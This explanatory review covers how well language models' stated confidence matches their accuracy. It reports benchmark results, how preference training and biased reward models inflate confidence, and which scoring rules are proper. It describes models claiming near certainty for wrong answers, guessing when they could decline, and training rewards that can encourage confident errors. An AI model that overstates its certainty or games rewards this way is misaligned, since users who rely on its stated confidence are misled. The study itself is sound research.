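| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,790 ready-made answers to judge, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 95.7% | 52.1% |

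On the logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was justified. It made three errors, close to the roughly two that its stated confidence implied. DeepSeek-R1 was also right nearly every time, but it made four errors when its stated confidence implied about 0.25, so its accuracy was too low to support 99.7% confidence.

On the trivia questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even more confident and made more than four times as many errors per question. Its stated confidence averaged 99.4%, so at most about one answer in fifteen could have had a confidence below 90%. Some of these errors may come from wrong or ambiguous recorded answers, since all five reasoning models scored between 83% and 86% on this set. But o3 was about as accurate with an average stated confidence of 83%, so a model could answer these questions without claiming near certainty.

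For the HaluEval questions, the prompt presented a ready-made answer as the model's own and asked how likely it was to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed nearly every answer, while o3's estimates averaged 54%, close to the share of answers that were correct. o3 was underconfident on science questions, where its stated confidence averaged 83% but it was right 98% of the time.

Some models claim near certainty for almost every answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes one such case, a small language model that runs on people's own devices. Across 2,900 factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and 67.9% of all its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. The model was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so its stated confidence could not be used to tell them apart.

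A reader who sees "99%" therefore needs to know how accurate the model is on that kind of question. This is often hard to find out, because people tend to ask models about things they can't easily judge themselves.

### More recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions that they kept private. A quarter of the questions were exacting calculations and a quarter were puzzles about objects in space. Another quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were about facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. After each answer, the model gave a whole number from 0 to 100, where 25 meant a random guess among the four options.

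ffrench-Constant and colleagues graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, even though all five were right more than half the time, because they were so confident in their wrong answers.

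On the calculations, nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated, so high stated confidence was usually justified. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly new model, which scored 0.367 overall. It almost always stated a confidence either near 25% or above 80%, and its confidence had little to do with whether it was right. On the unknowable questions, most models were underconfident, which is the safer error. They stated about 25% confidence and were right more often than that.

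These scores cover the whole scale and don't isolate the claims nearest to 100%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit from September 2026, looks more directly at confident mistakes. Leading models from six developers answered questions and rated their confidence. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence above 80%. Under a second, provisional scoring, which reclassified some answers as correct, the share fell to about 50%.

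The 72% is the share of wrong answers that were confident, not the share of confident answers that were wrong. If a model states 95% every time and is right 95% of the time, all its mistakes will be confident even though it is perfectly calibrated. But the audit also found that models stating 90% to 100% were right far less often than that. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in this range, which makes it hard to pick out the doubtful ones, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely.

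In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a much harder test (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success on these was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

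The model settled nine open conjectures, all with computer-checked proofs, but its calibration was very poor. It solved three of the eight problems to which it gave 80% to 89% confidence, and it did not solve the only one to which it gave 90%. Khaitan and colleagues write that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a full proof.

The ranking was still useful. If we pick one solved and one unsolved problem at random, there is about a 71% chance that the model gave the solved one a higher probability. The problems it rated at 75% or more were over three times as likely to be solved as the rest. A mathematician could use the model's probabilities to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

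### When confidence ought to fall

In all these tests, a model's confidence depends on its knowledge. Another way to test confidence is to change the situation so that it should drop, and see whether it does.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, compared models' confidence with their accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. On the original questions, GPT-5 was well calibrated, averaging 81% confidence and answering 83% correctly. Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged 99% confidence and was right half the time. Adding a warning that clinical details might be missing had little effect on either model's confidence. Ignoring the warning was arguably reasonable, since the questions hadn't changed and the warning didn't affect accuracy.

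The second experiment's results are more troubling. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 still chose one of the wrong medical answers 80.8% of the time. Its confidence did reflect the change, falling to an average of 69%, and fewer than one in five of its answers were both wrong and highly confident. The other four models chose wrong answers between 62% and 80% of the time, and their average confidence ranged from 86% to almost 100%.

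The replacement option was a little unfair, because a model that recognized the right answer was missing could not choose "none of these". But a calibrated model should still give a low probability to whatever it picks in that position. A doctor or software will sometimes give a model a list of diagnoses that omits the correct one, and these results suggest that the model's stated confidence may be a poor warning of the omission.

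Debates can test models' confidence without an answer key. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, both sides privately estimated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance of winning.

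The models' average stated chance of winning a debate rose from 73% at the start to 83% by the end, although each side had seen the other's arguments. When models debated copies of themselves, the average rose from 64% to 75%. Even when the prompt said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50% to 57%. Prasad and Nguyen compare this with a study of college debaters, who put their chances at 65% on average, so people are overconfident in debates too. The models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The design can still expose overconfidence on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

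### When models say something is very unlikely

There is much less evidence about how accurate models are when they give probabilities near zero. In most studies, researchers ask a model how sure it is of its chosen answer, and the figure is rarely near zero. Studies that cover low probabilities tend to group everything below 10% together, so they can't show whether a claim of 1% deserves more trust than a claim of 8%.

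KalshiBench provides a little evidence here. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events a probability below 10%, averaging 5.4%. At that average, about two should have happened, but seven did. If its 20 forecasts above 90% are included, Claude was wrong in 13 of 56 cases, while its own probabilities implied about three errors. The study of 1,367 events found o3 reliable in this range, so the two forecasting tests again give different results.

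*AI4Fire* (2026) tested models, including current ones, on estimating the probability of wildfire in 386 cases. GPT-6 Astra gave a probability of 10% or less in 355 of them, and 29% of those burned. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes gave a probability of exactly zero, meaning that fire could not happen. It did so for 44 cases in one version of the test, of which six (about 14%) burned, and for 48 cases in another, of which three (about 6%) burned.

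The figure for GPT-6 Astra overstates the problem. Fires had occurred in about a third of the cases, far more often than in nature, because the researchers had deliberately included many of them. A model that reasoned from the natural rate would give low probabilities and look badly wrong on this sample. *AI4Fire* therefore also rescored the forecasts after multiplying every model's odds by a constant to allow for the higher rate. After this correction, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 were each, in one version of the test, about as well calibrated as chance variation would allow.

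Such a correction cannot fix Gemini's forecasts of 0%, because multiplying odds of zero still gives zero. A wrong background rate could explain a forecast of 1% for a fire that then happened, but not a forecast that ruled the fire out. Anyone who uses a model to screen for rare dangers relies on its very low probabilities, and there is little evidence so far that models assign these well.

### Guessing without stating a confidence

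Some widely quoted figures on "hallucination" measure something else, namely how often a model answers when it could have declined. The best known come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it consists of 3,000 factual questions with open answers. The models may decline to answer, and the firm defines the hallucination rate as

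wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Correct answers don't count toward this rate, which is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining. Suppose two models each get 700 of 1,000 questions right. The first guesses wrongly on 240 of the rest and declines 60, so its rate is 80%. The second guesses wrongly on 30 and declines 270, so its rate is 10%. Neither model has given a probability for its answers, so the rates don't measure calibration. The first could even be well calibrated if it gave low confidence to its guesses when asked.

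A model with a high hallucination rate can still give mostly reliable answers. In the firm's results for late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave no full answer to about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, although only about 13% of the answers it gave would be wrong.

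Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B was next, at 8%. Its name indicates about 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a model with little knowledge can score well on this measure by declining to answer often enough.

Willingness to guess can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Users will therefore see fewer wrong answers in cases where the model could have admitted ignorance, but they can't tell from this rate how far to trust GPT-6 Astra when it says it is 99% sure of an answer.

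## Where a model's stated confidence comes from and how preference training raises it

In experiments, a model's stated confidence depends on whether its answer is right, whether the model will later stick to that answer, and whose answer it appears to be. Preference training tends to raise stated confidence because its reward models give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

### Commitment and correctness

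Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested models in two stages. In the first, a model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer. In the second, it saw its answer again and either committed to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or replied "I don't know". During the first stage, the model had no information about the second.

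For four models that answered without lengthy reasoning, including GPT-4o, a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 51% to 68% of the time, where 50% is chance. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to an answer or withhold it better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 16 percentage points on average over 46 tests, which also covered four reasoning models. In the first four models, token probabilities ranked the right answer higher 62% to 80% of the time and predicted the later choice about equally well.

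On a set of science and engineering questions, Google's Gemma 4 gave the maximum confidence rating of 100 to more than 98% of its answers, although all four models got fewer than half of the questions right. Its ratings therefore gave almost no information about which answers were right.

If a model withholds every answer below some confidence level, its stated confidence will be a better predictor of whether it answers than of whether the answer is correct, even if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. This could explain the gap between the two. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered (64% at the median) but not whether the answer was correct (49%). The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence, which is doubtful for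 reasoning models, because their stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

The model's internal activity fits the same account. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier was applied to the activity just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it. Its success rate was 94% at distinguishing answers the model would commit to from those it would withhold, but only 66% at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Shifting this activity in a direction associated with low stated confidence made the model withhold more answers. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of internal components that raise the model's stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably.

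"Commitment" here doesn't mean that the model weighs the consequences of a mistake. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers and found that several leading models changed neither their stated confidence nor their decisions to answer. A higher penalty doesn't change the chance of being right, so stated confidence should stay the same, but the models should have considered the penalty when deciding whether to answer.

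### Whose answer it is and how the prompt asks

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that separate the user's turns from its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Six open models reported an average of 18 percentage points more confidence in answers in their own turn when they replied with a percentage, and 27 points more when they chose a phrase such as "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

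The researchers asked for a confidence figure for each of the four options in turn. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. Depending on how the prompt requested confidence, they totaled between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when presented as the user's. A model can therefore report 80% confidence in one answer and nearly as much in two others that contradict it.

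Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since it would otherwise have given a different one. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers had assigned it all four answers. They recommend moving the answer into the user's turn before asking for confidence. This reduces the overconfidence without retraining, though the totals above show that much of it remains.

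The spelling of an answer can affect a model's stated confidence more than whether the answer is right, even when the prompt doesn't say whose answer it is. Kim and Kang supplied answers to five small open models and let them write only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another correct form. Across all the question sets, they gave a correct answer only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less.

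Token probabilities changed much more. The same answers had an average token probability of 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that asked for a guess and a confidence figure. Calibration measured with one prompt may therefore not hold with another, for either kind of confidence.

### What happens to calibration after pretraining

Pretraining rewards accurate token probabilities. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a phrase continues with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a model that assigns 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible, while one that assigns 99% and 1% has an average loss of 1.39. The reward applies only to these next-token probabilities, not to any claim about how sure the model is.

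OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early example of what later training can do. On part of MMLU, the pretrained model's token probabilities for the answer options had an expected calibration error of 0.007. After further training, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in their six open models and also measured stated confidence. These are the average calibration errors over all four options:

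| Kind of confidence | After pretraining only | After later training, in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

A model that gave every option 100% would have an error of 0.75, since one option in four is right. Stated percentages were thus already poor before later training, which brought them closer to that worst case. The chat format accounted for only a small part of the rise in the token-probability error.

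Later training usually has two stages, and this comparison can't separate their effects. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, and the second is preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, one after each stage of training. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the preference-trained version, which was significantly miscalibrated. Developers had trained that last version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses comparisons between answers without a separate reward model.

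*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar contrast after training one small model on identical data by different methods. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The DPO comparisons paired each correct answer with a random wrong option or a blank instead of using human preferences, so a human dislike of hedging can't explain the result. Optimising for the preferred answer can damage calibration even when that answer is always correct. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that identified instruction tuning and machine-written training data, rather than preference training, as the main causes of poor calibration.

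### Why reward models favour confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models respond to a confidence score itself. They took prompts from RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10. They then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to the answers.

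When two copies of the same answer differed only in the attached confidence score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, for both better and worse answers. When the better answer carried a low score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without scores. Data for training reward models rarely include such scores, so the bias probably carries over from a preference for confident wording over hesitant wording.

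Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of models before and after preference training on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models' confidence ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the source of the bias in the wording of answers. They gave an openly available reward model questions about capital cities, with replies phrased in different ways. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" and −1.86 for hedged ones such as "I think it's". The reward model therefore penalised both emphasis and hedging, but hedging more.

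The human comparisons used to train this reward model show a weaker version of the same pattern. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters were therefore biased against uncertainty, but they did not prefer emphatic certainty to a plain statement.

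These differences are small, and part of the bias may be justified. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to answer with markers of confidence, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. A rater who objected only to wrong answers would therefore still reject more hedged answers than emphatic ones. But a reward model that learns to penalise hedging will also penalise it when doubt is appropriate. Readers also treat plain answers much like emphatic ones. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

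The bias persists in reward models newer than those of 2024. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and the top model in a current ranking. All five gave a wrong answer a lower score when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", although ideally this hedge would raise the score. Hedging a correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one, by 22.6% on average.

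Fein and colleagues then identified the direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponds to hedging, and removed it. Afterwards, the models scored direct wording higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they didn't. They evidently contained some usable information about their own errors that the bias had hidden.

### How a mild bias becomes near certainty

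Developers usually add a KL penalty to preference training, which penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities. Without this penalty, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the model with the highest expected reward gives probability 1 to the top-scoring answer and 0 to all the others, however narrow its lead. This is called preference collapse because minority preferences disappear from the model's output.

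The penalty softens the effect but doesn't remove it. If β is the strength of the penalty, the odds between two answers after fully optimised training are

new odds = original odds × (preference odds)^(1/β),

where the preference odds are the odds that the reward model gives to one answer being preferred over the other. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) works with the case β = 1. Suppose the original model gives an answer 90% and the reward model predicts that 90% of people prefer it. The new odds are 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, so the answer's probability rises to almost 99%, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

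A weaker penalty makes this more extreme. Suppose a model is equally likely to write the confidence ratings "9" and "6", and the reward model favours "9" by only 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds at the training optimum are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model will write "9" instead of "6" about 98% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* used an even smaller β of 0.05 for DPO, where it plays the same role. Actual training may stop short of the optimum, but the arithmetic shows how a slight bias in the reward could produce the clustering that Leng and colleagues observed.

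### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each better and worse answer appears once with a high confidence score and once with a low one, and the training minimises

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high)).

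Here R is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Raising the reward for high confidence on better answers lowers the first term, and raising the reward for low confidence on worse answers lowers the second.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s from the answer, scores what is left, and compares that score r with a running average of recent scores:

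adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5).

With a running average of 1, the adjustment works like this:

| Score of the answer alone | Stated confidence | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.2 |
| −1 | 90% | −2.6 |
| −1 | 30% | −0.2 |

High confidence now raises the reward only when the answer scores above average. But PPO-C doesn't reward accurate probabilities. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving an answer that scores 3 and a 40% chance of giving one that scores −1. Its expected score is 1.4, which is above average, so the formula gives the highest expected reward for stating 100%. A proper scoring rule would give the highest expected reward for stating 60%. The formula also depends on the reward model's score for the answer, which may be wrong.

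In tests on two open models, both corrections generally reduced calibration error. These are some of the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without showing its reasoning:

| Questions | Before preference training | After ordinary PPO | After PPO-M | After PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
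| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Ordinary PPO improved calibration in the first three rows, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. Calibration probably improved because accuracy rose faster than confidence. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, so confidence rose from about 93% to 94%. Preference training can therefore increase stated confidence without increasing calibration error, if the model also gets better at the task. On the other model, Mistral-7B, ordinary PPO slightly raised the error on five of six question sets.

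The corrections reduced the worst overconfidence much less. On GSM8K, the model was right 11% of the time after ordinary PPO, with an average stated confidence of about 99%. After PPO-C, it was right 10% of the time, and its confidence was still about 91%. With either correction, stated confidence was still a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Llama3-8B's right answers had higher stated confidence than its wrong ones only 49% to 61% of the time, depending on the question set. Most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. Scores on two tests of conversation and problem-solving stayed close to those after ordinary PPO.

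### Rewarding only correct answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically, so they don't need a reward model. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), for example, the reinforcement learning reward depends on whether the final answer matches the recorded one. This avoids the raters' bias against hedging, but it provides no training target for the confidence a model states.

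Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states confidence c, then

expected reward = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The stated confidence c doesn't appear in the result, so a model that writes "100%" after every answer gets the same reward as one that is perfectly calibrated. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) therefore classes this reward as having no bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence. The model's earlier habits of stating confidence can persist, or change as a side effect of learning to solve problems. Developers can avoid this by adding a scoring rule to the reward, as some have begun to do.

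*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that this training can suppress refusals and increase confident errors, much as benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. It cites several studies in which models' stated confidence stayed high on wrong answers and could rise as their reasoning grew longer.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite tendency. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six question sets, and the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct placed more than 80% of its answers in two confidence bins, centred on 85% and 95%. R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model with the same base, used more of the scale, and above 60% its stated confidence closely matched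 its accuracy. Its calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary model, although both answered about 72% of the questions correctly.

To see why, Yoon and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at different points and had the model state its answer and confidence. On one question, the model answered "Cleisthenes" every time, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles as an alternative and rose again after it ruled him out. When the researchers removed such checking and backtracking from the reasoning, calibration became significantly worse. Ordinary models improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason the same way.

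These results support the idea that reasoning before answering helps, but not necessarily that training with a reward for correctness does. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on another model's worked solutions. The highest option in the experiment, "almost certain", covered 90% to 100%, so the study can't show whether reasoning makes a claim of 99% more reliable than a claim of 91%.

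More graded confidence can still reflect how committed a model is to its answer. In 15 of 16 tests in Kumaran's experiment, reasoning models' stated confidence predicted whether they would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The gap was about as large as for the other models.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) reports similarly poor results for six leading models on one narrow task, identifying an author's age from writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so on this task stated confidence was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

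## How scoring rules penalise extreme claims

A scoring rule grades a model's stated confidence against what happened, whereas a reward for correct answers alone does not depend on that confidence. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating its true belief.

The two best-known proper rules are the Brier score and the log score. Both are losses in the versions below, so lower is better, and c is the stated confidence in an answer.

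| Rule | Loss if the answer is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − c)² | c² |
| Log | −ln c | −ln(1 − c) |

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (c − p)² depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when c = p, so the Brier score is proper.

The expected log loss is −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its slope as c changes is

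(c − p) ÷ [c(1 − c)],

which is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above it. The loss is therefore lowest at c = p, and the log score is proper too.

### Near certainty under each rule

Both rules favour honesty, but they charge very different prices for a confident mistake.

| Stated confidence | Brier loss if right | Brier loss if wrong | Log loss if right | Log loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
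| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence already receives 98% of the maximum penalty, so claiming higher confidence adds little to it. Under the log score, each tenfold cut in the claimed error rate adds 2.3 to the penalty when the answer is wrong.

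Suppose a model is right 99% of the time. The table below shows how much its expected loss per answer rises if it states a confidence other than 99%.

| Stated confidence | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 99.9% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 99.99% | 0.000098 | 0.036 |
| 100% | 0.0001 | infinite |

When the true probability is 99%, claiming 90% adds 81 times as much expected loss under the Brier score as claiming 100%. The Brier score also penalises overstatement much less steeply than the log score. At a claim of 99.9%, the slope of the expected loss is about 0.018 under Brier and 9 under log, a ratio of 500. *Confidence Bench*, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, reports Brier scores to three decimal places, so on a test like theirs the extra loss of 0.000081 from claiming 99.9% would usually disappear in the rounding.

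Brier loss and log loss can disagree about which model scores better. For example, on a test of 1,000 questions, one model might always give 99% confidence and get 10 wrong, while another always gives 99.9% and gets 9 wrong. The second model makes nine times as many errors as its stated confidence implies, but its total Brier loss is lower, at 8.98 against 9.90, because making one fewer error reduces the loss by more than its overconfidence adds. Its total log loss is higher, at 63.2 against 56.0.

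### Why a linear score pushes every claim to the top

A simpler rule would give c points for a right answer and take away c points for a wrong one. It sounds fair, since greater confidence raises both the gain and the loss. But the expected score is

pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c,

a straight line in c. If p is above one half, the line slopes upwards and the best claim is 100%, whether the chance of being right is 51% or 99%. If p is below one half, the best claim is the lowest allowed. Grading by the absolute gap between confidence and outcome has the same defect. So does the PPO-C reward in the previous section, which is also linear in the stated confidence.

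*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) wrongly treats a rule of this kind as proper. A model first plays 50 rounds of a game. In each round it answers a four-option question, states its confidence and sees a score. A record of the game then goes at the start of the prompt for new questions, along with an instruction to think step by step. The main version uses a log score, scaled so that random guessing at 25% confidence earns nothing. A claim of 90% earns 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong, while a claim of 99%, the highest that counts, earns 60 or loses 187.

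For comparison, Fang and colleagues also tried a "symmetric linear" rule, which they describe as strictly proper. With k options, it gives c − 1/k for a right answer and −(c − 1/k) for a wrong one. The expected score is

p(c − 1/k) − (1 − p)(c − 1/k) = (2p − 1)(c − 1/k),

which is again a straight line, so the rule is not proper. With four options and a 70% chance of being right, an honest claim of 70% has an expected score of 0.18, and a claim of 99% has one of 0.30. Under their log rule, the honest claim earns about 19 points on average and the claim of 99% loses about 14.

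In the experiment, the choice of rule made little difference. The log rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, but the average gap in expected calibration error was only 0.011. This doesn't support Fang and colleagues' conclusion that others can use whichever rule is easier to set up, because the models were never trained to maximise the score. Under either rule, they received a record that listed their accuracy and average confidence as well as the score, and labelled them "overconfident" where that applied. Training a model on the linear score would reward it for claiming 99% on every answer more likely right than wrong.

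The game contributed only part of the method's benefit. Averaged over four models and three question sets, calibration error was 0.311 at the start. It fell to 0.279 with the game record alone, 0.166 with step-by-step reasoning alone, and 0.130 with both.

### Should a false certainty cost without limit?

The argument for the log score is that a claim of 100% rules out any error, so no finite number of correct answers can make up for a wrong answer given at 100%. The log score also measures evidence in the same way as Bayes' rule. When two forecasters assign probabilities to the same answers, the difference between their total log losses is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For 1,000 answers with 10 errors, stating 99% for each gives a total log loss of 56.0, and stating 99.9% gives 70.1. The difference of 14.1 means that this record is about 1.3 million times as likely if the true accuracy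 is 99% as if it is 99.9%. The Brier totals, 9.90 and 9.98, rank the two claims in the same order but don't give a likelihood ratio.

One item can dominate the total log loss, and that item may be the evaluator's own mistake. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly and states 99.99% confidence each time, but 10 of the recorded answers are wrong. Its log loss is 92.2, and it would have been 56.0 had the model stated 99%. The corresponding Brier totals are 10.0 and 9.9. Both rules reward agreement with the answer key, so both favour the lower claim here, but the difference is much larger under the log score. Such errors are common enough to matter. Some of the recorded answers in FermiEval were doubtful, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that language models used as graders sometimes mark long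 wrong answers as correct.

Models may also round their confidence up to 100%, and one wrong answer at 100% makes the log loss infinite. Evaluators therefore usually clip the stated probabilities, raising anything below a small number ε to ε and lowering anything above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The largest possible loss is then −ln ε, which is 4.6 for a cap at 99% and 13.8 for a cap at 99.9999%.

The choice of cap can decide which model scores better. Suppose two models each make one error in 1,000 answers, one always stating 99% and the other always stating 100%. The first has a total log loss of 14.6. With a cap at 99.9%, the second has a lower loss, 7.9, because the cap replaces its claim of certainty with a figure that happens to match its actual accuracy. With a cap at 99.9999999%, its loss rises to 20.7, worse than the first model's. A cap also removes any reason to distinguish between confidence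 levels above it. In the game that Fang and colleagues designed, a model gained nothing by separating answers it had a 99% chance of getting right from those with a 99.99% chance.

The Brier score is safer for comparing models on a broad set of questions with an imperfect answer key, as long as nobody treats a good score as support for the claims nearest to 100%. The log score is better for testing those claims, provided that the outcomes are reliable and the evaluator publishes the cap and the number of answers it affected. It is also better for forecasts of rare harm. If an accident has a one in a thousand chance and an overseer puts it at one in a million, the expected extra Brier loss is about 0.000001, while the expected extra log loss is about 0.006. Even with the log score, exposing the mistake would take thousands of such forecasts.

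A scoring rule with no limit on its penalties causes a further problem when developers use it as a training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a log score to a reward for correctness can encourage a model to give wrong answers.

### Why ordinary benchmarks reward guessing

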